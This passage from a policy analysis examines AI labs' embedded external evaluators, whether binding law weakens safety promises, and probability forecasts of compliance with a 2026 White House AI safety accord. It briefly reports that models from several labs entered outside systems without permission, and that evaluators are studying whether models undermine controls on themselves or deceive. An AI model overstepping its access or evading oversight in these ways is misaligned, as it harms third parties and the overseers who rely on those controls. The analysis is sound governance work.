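Another way to find breaches is to let outsiders work inside the company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff the kind of access its own employees have. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors if it were public, so METR is to examine it and publish its conclusions.

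A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI behaviour: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

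| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | What falls within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes the findings | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

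Neither company lets an outside body assign the evaluators or hold their fees, which were central features of the Gujarat audit experiment. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR relies on donations, and in past evaluations it accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies, but no fees. Payment could create more of a conflict of interest for a commercial evaluator such as the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic also uses and which is one of its business partners.

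METR's first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

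That trust may still be worth having. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence Anthropic originally gave, but other evidence led it to agree. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could not have learned either fact.

Critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but governments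 appoint bank supervisors and give them legal powers.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a release or fine anyone. But it can publish, and outsiders would notice if Anthropic expelled it. The arrangement makes it more likely that someone will find a breach, but any punishment has to come from others.

The main complaint about OpenAI concerns access. Altman pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the November agreements fall short of that pledge. The agreements may be a first step, since OpenAI calls them a pilot. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so it can report if the scope proves too narrow.

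Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims. A legally enforceable safety framework could supply those claims. An evaluator could check whether the company ran the tests it promised before a release, and the attorney general could act on the finding. But SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and doesn't require them to hire any or give them a particular level of access. Its whistleblower protections cover employees, so they may not cover a METR researcher who works at Anthropic but isn't employed by it.

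### Do companies promise less when the promise binds?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a looser one, which says "may" instead of "will", leaves thresholds to the company's judgement and drops promises it might not want to keep. The objection to laws like SB 53 is that they could lead companies to replace ambitious promises with ones that are impossible to break.

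The timing of the four companies' retreats from their promises to halt only partly supports the objection. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened theirs by April 2025, months before California passed the law. Google DeepMind dropped its promise altogether that September, while the bill awaited the governor's signature. Anthropic and Meta changed theirs after the law took effect, but Anthropic's stated reasons would have applied without any law.

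Anthropic's safety documents are better evidence that legal force affects how companies word their promises. In December 2025 the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious goals in the one the state is less likely to enforce, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both. A forecaster should check which document contains a promise before counting the threat of a fine as a reason the company will keep it.

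To measure the law's effect, researchers would need to compare changes in wording at companies above and below the $500 million threshold. The comparison would be difficult because there are few such companies and the largest ones also face the most competition.

Supporters can reply that a weaker promise can prevent more harm if it is legally binding. Suppose a strict voluntary promise would prevent ten units of harm if kept, but has only a 20% chance of being kept, so it prevents two units on average. A weaker promise that would prevent four units if kept does better if legal force raises the chance of keeping it above 50%. If a small fine raises that chance only to 30%, the weaker promise prevents 1.2 units on average, and the public is worse off than with the strict voluntary promise.

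The reply therefore depends on how strong the law is. It is more convincing for the EU's rules, which can impose much larger fines than SB 53 and set minimum requirements that a company can't remove by rewriting its own commitments. SB 53 has a maximum fine of $1 million and no minimum standard for safeguards, so the reply is convincing there mainly when keeping the promise costs little, as with publishing a risk report on the day of release. Keeping a promise to halt development could cost a company billions, and the fine would hardly affect its decision.

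Legislators could also make it harder for companies to reword their commitments. SB 53 lets a company publish a changed framework up to 30 days after changing it. A stricter rule would delay changes until 30 days after publication and hold any model already in testing to the old version. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have relied on a new condition it published on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

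## Forecasting whether the White House accord of September 2026 will be kept

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement on AI safety. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, did not sign.

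Each company promised four layers of checks on its most capable models:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

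The clause on hacking followed a run of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own during testing.

The accord gave no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the five commitments from the White House's statement.

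| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

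### What the companies stood to gain

The companies received no money for signing. Their main benefit was that the government would keep letting them regulate themselves, since Trump still opposed federal legislation, as Duball reported. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump also repeated his support for building data centres at the announcement, though they have drawn local protests, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*.

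Trump held both positions before anyone signed, so the accord protected benefits the companies already had. They would lose those benefits only if a breach changed his mind or gave Congress a reason to act. The accord says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Settling the wording

A forecaster needs to record the wording of both the September accord and the December statement, because they differ. In September the companies promised to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". The December promise, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, was to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", with no mention of independence or an evaluator. Formal compliance here means meeting the December wording, and substantive compliance means meeting the September wording, which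 states the purpose.

News reports also describe the third commitment differently. The Jerusalem Post calls it a process for internal controls that monitor models "around critical areas", Stan calls it a roadmap and timeline, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds separate roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the "critical areas" were still not fully defined. The forecast below counts this commitment as kept if the company publishes a document that describes its planned controls and gives at least one date.

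Finally, the record has to name the company that must act. Reports in September named xAI, while the December statement names SpaceX. The last item therefore requires a meeting of a SpaceX board committee, and a meeting of xAI managers would not count.

### A starting rate of about 70%

The best comparison is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which also had a fixed date, carried no penalty and required little of the companies. All six signatories of the accord published one, but xAI missed the date, so five count as successes. The correction used earlier for a state with a short record gives (5 + 6) ÷ (6 + 10), or 69%.

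That figure is for one company and one item. The next step is to adjust it for the company's interest, verification, penalties and attention.

| Item | Cost to the company | Who can check | Attention to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Very low, since it can name existing staff | The company and its auditor | Low |
| External auditor | A small fee, but the findings could delay a release | The auditor, if it is free to speak | Medium |
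| Roadmap | Low, unless someone later quotes it in court | Anyone | Medium |
| Minimum standards | Low if they describe current practice | Only the company, unless it publishes them | Low |
| Board meeting | Very low | The directors | Low |

The low costs are the main reason to raise the estimate. Two of the companies also have investors to reassure. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. A missed White House deadline would be awkward to explain to new shareholders. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive had just faced a Senate committee over chips reaching China. The company therefore has a different reason to stay on good terms with officials.

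None of the items has a penalty. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the deadlines, as calling the accord nonbinding. The task force sounded tougher at its first meeting in October, when it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it attached no sanction to the December dates, so F is zero and any pressure has to come through L.

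The companies are under some pressure to keep the accord. The first deadline falls days before a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over, and an early failure would help those who want a law. With only six signatories, each company can expect its own breach to matter. But Trump can veto a bill, so one missed deadline is still unlikely to lead to regulation.

Attention to the accord will probably fade. Its December deadlines made the news, but New Year's Eve is a bad time to check who met them. The groups that tracked the Seoul promise are likely to check anyway. The White House may also announce that everyone complied, but Trump signed the accord, so his administration has a reason to report success.

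### The forecast

The percentages below are judgements. Each is the chance for an average signatory, so 85% means that about five of the six should comply.

| Item | Formal compliance | Substantive compliance | Test of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 95% | 50% | The team can delay a test or release, and leaders act on its warnings |
| External auditor | 85% | 35% | An auditor without commercial ties sees enough to find a failed control, and publishes its conclusions |
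| Roadmap | 75% | 35% | The named controls would have covered the 2026 incidents, and the company meets its own dates |
| Minimum standards | 80% | 30% | A model can fail them, and the company holds back one that does |
| Board meeting | 75% | 30% | Independent directors see the auditor's findings and follow up on them |

**Safety team.** OpenAI and Google arguably had safety teams before they signed, since both had internal groups reviewing their models' risks. Other companies can give existing staff a new title. The figure for substance is lower because OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu cites. The staff who saw the problem lacked the power to make the company act.

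**External auditor.** Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly met this commitment, because both had outside evaluators working inside the company by November. The other four had 28 days from the meeting to sign a contract. The estimated chance of compliance is 95% for each of the first two and 80% for each of the others, which averages 85%.

Whether Anthropic has already complied depends on how "hire" is interpreted. METR, its main evaluator, accepts no fees from AI companies, so on a strict reading it is a partner rather than a hired auditor. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture, which could satisfy the wording but is less independent. A company could therefore fail to meet the accord's wording and still achieve more of its purpose than a rival that met it.

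The chance of substantive compliance varies more. It is about 70% for Anthropic, where METR has already published one assessment, 50% for OpenAI, whose evaluators have narrower assignments, and about 20% for each of the other four. The average is 33%, rounded to 35%. Stan points out that the December commitments set no date for finishing an audit, and according to TechSpot, a company can apparently choose its own evaluator and keep the findings private. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but these omissions are plain from the accord's text.

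The roadmap is the only item that requires a company to say something in public, so it is the easiest promise to check and also the easiest to break. Anthropic already publishes a roadmap of safety goals and may only need to extend it. Lawyers for the other companies will want their roadmaps to be vague. California is suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards, and a roadmap full of exact controls and dates would give a future prosecutor more to use against the company. A company advised this way will probably publish its roadmap on time but commit to little in it.

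**Minimum standards.** All six companies have safety frameworks and could present part of them as the minimum. The December statement does not require them to publish the standards or have anyone approve them. Substantive compliance is unlikely because the larger developers have tended to soften standards that could hold back a popular model, as they did with their promises to halt.

**Board meeting.** The White House said that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January. A company that tries to meet that deadline but holds the meeting in March has still kept the literal promise. The chance of keeping the literal promise is therefore about 98%, so a forecast of it is not useful. The 75% in the table is for a stricter test, that the committee meets by the deadline and reviews compliance with the accord. OpenAI already has a board committee that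 can overrule its executives on safety, and other companies could give the job to an existing committee. The main risk is lateness, because the deadline is a Sunday and a company that waits for its next regular board meeting could miss it by a week or two.

A reasonable estimate of the chance that all six companies complete all three December items is 30%, much lower than the chance of any single outcome. If the 18 outcomes were independent, it would be about 5%. They aren't independent, because the loose wording helps every company and a late change of plan by the White House would affect them all. The companies can also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that, according to Faisal, will handle their contact with the task force.

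### Ten principles with little to score

In the same week, several developers signed a second set of promises in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles. These resulted from a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted them. LaCasse reports that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Under the ten principles, developers are to make AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control and protect the environment, with due regard for prudence, fairness and dignity.

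LaCasse gives no quantity, baseline, deadline or check for any of these goals, and says it is unclear whether they bind anyone. A percentage forecast for "honest by design" would be meaningless, because two observers could study the same model and disagree about whether it qualified. Four of the signatories had also signed the White House accord, so if they become more careful in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the principles were the cause.

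A forecaster can still ask narrower questions, such as whether any signatory will publish a report by December 2027 on what it changed because of the principles. A company could turn the environmental goal into a real target by giving its emissions in a base year and a figure for a later one. Until then, the checklist entries remain "not stated". The principles may be useful as a basis for later talks, but that does not mean companies will keep them.

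### The auditor promise, redrafted

The promise to hire an external auditor is the most useful one to repair, since a good auditor could check the other four. A version that outsiders could verify might read:

> By 31 March 2027 the company will engage one external auditor, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will draw by lot from a public list of qualified organisations. The auditor must own no shares in the company, have done no other paid work for it in the past two years, and have had no part in designing the controls under review. The company will pay a fixed fee through NIST. The auditor will examine the controls on every model that the company trains with more than 10^26 computing operations, or releases, between 1 January and 30 June 2027. It will choose at least 20% of the company's own safety tests and repeat them. By 30 September 2027 the auditor will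 publish a report that lists the controls it tested, those that failed and what it could not see. The company may remove only details that would help an attacker, and the auditor will describe any removals. If the report is late, the company will give outsiders no access to any new frontier model until the auditor publishes it. The company will include this commitment in the safety framework it publishes under California law.

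The rules on choosing, paying and re-checking the auditor follow the Gujarat experiment. The rule about designing the controls addresses one of Desai's examples, in which a firm helps build a system and then gives it a favourable report. Desai also asks for reports to state their scope and limits clearly, so that customers don't mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement.

The last paragraph adds the missing penalty. California can fine a company for breaking the promise once it is in the company's framework, but the pause in releases would cost a large company far more than the fine. A company could ignore the pause, but the sale of its new model would be public.

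The redraft has drawbacks. It moves the first deadline back three months because NIST would need time to draw up a list, and NIST might need new staff or authority to run the lottery. Few organisations can do this work, so the lottery might have only a handful of names. An auditor could also cause a delay that was not the company's fault, so the clause would need a quick way to replace an auditor that failed to deliver.

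Companies would also be less likely to sign it. A company that did sign might have a 60% chance of complying formally, against 85% under the present wording, because there is much more to get wrong. But its chance of complying substantively might rise from 35% to 50%. A government that wants high formal compliance on 1 January will therefore prefer the present wording.

### What to look for on 1 January and 1 February

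On 1 January 2027 a forecaster can check each company for:

- a roadmap dated 31 December or earlier, saving a copy in case the company edits it
- the name of the auditor, with confirmation from the auditor if possible
- the name of the internal team's head, and who that person reports to
- any change to the deadlines before they passed, which makes the item "amended"

On 1 February the list is:

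- the title and date of the minimum standards, and whether the company has published them
- whether the board committee met, on what date, and which directors attended
- whether the directors saw anything from the external auditor
- phrases such as "on track" or "under way", which mean that the company has not finished

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, which puts its deadline around 12 February. It has also commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability". If officials intend to say anything about who complied, the deadline is a natural time to do it.

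Evidence can arrive late even when a company acted on time, so the formal results should stay open until the end of February. A company that has not published a roadmap by then has missed that item, because publishing was the promise. If it has reported nothing on the other four items, the forecaster records them as "disappeared without report" and excludes them from the score. The forecaster should report how many items were excluded, since a high score based on only two companies that reported would mean little.

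A simple way to score the rest is to count a kept promise as 1 and a missed one as 0, square the gap between each forecast and its result, and average the squares. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The table compares the 85% forecast for hiring an auditor with the unadjusted 70%.

| Companies that hire an auditor | Score for 85% | Score for 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Six of six | 0.02 | 0.09 |
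| Five of six | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Four of six | 0.26 | 0.22 |

If only four of the six companies comply, the starting rate would have been a better forecast without adjustment, which would suggest giving less weight to low cost and the threat of legislation next time. A single round can't settle whether those factors deserve less weight, because the six companies face the same deadline in the same political climate and may all succeed or fail together.

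The substantive forecasts will take longer to check. By the end of 2027, audit reports should have appeared or be noticeably missing, and there should be a record of whether any company held back a model. Two people should then independently score each company against the tests in the forecast table, without changing the tests to suit what happened. They should also record any disagreements.
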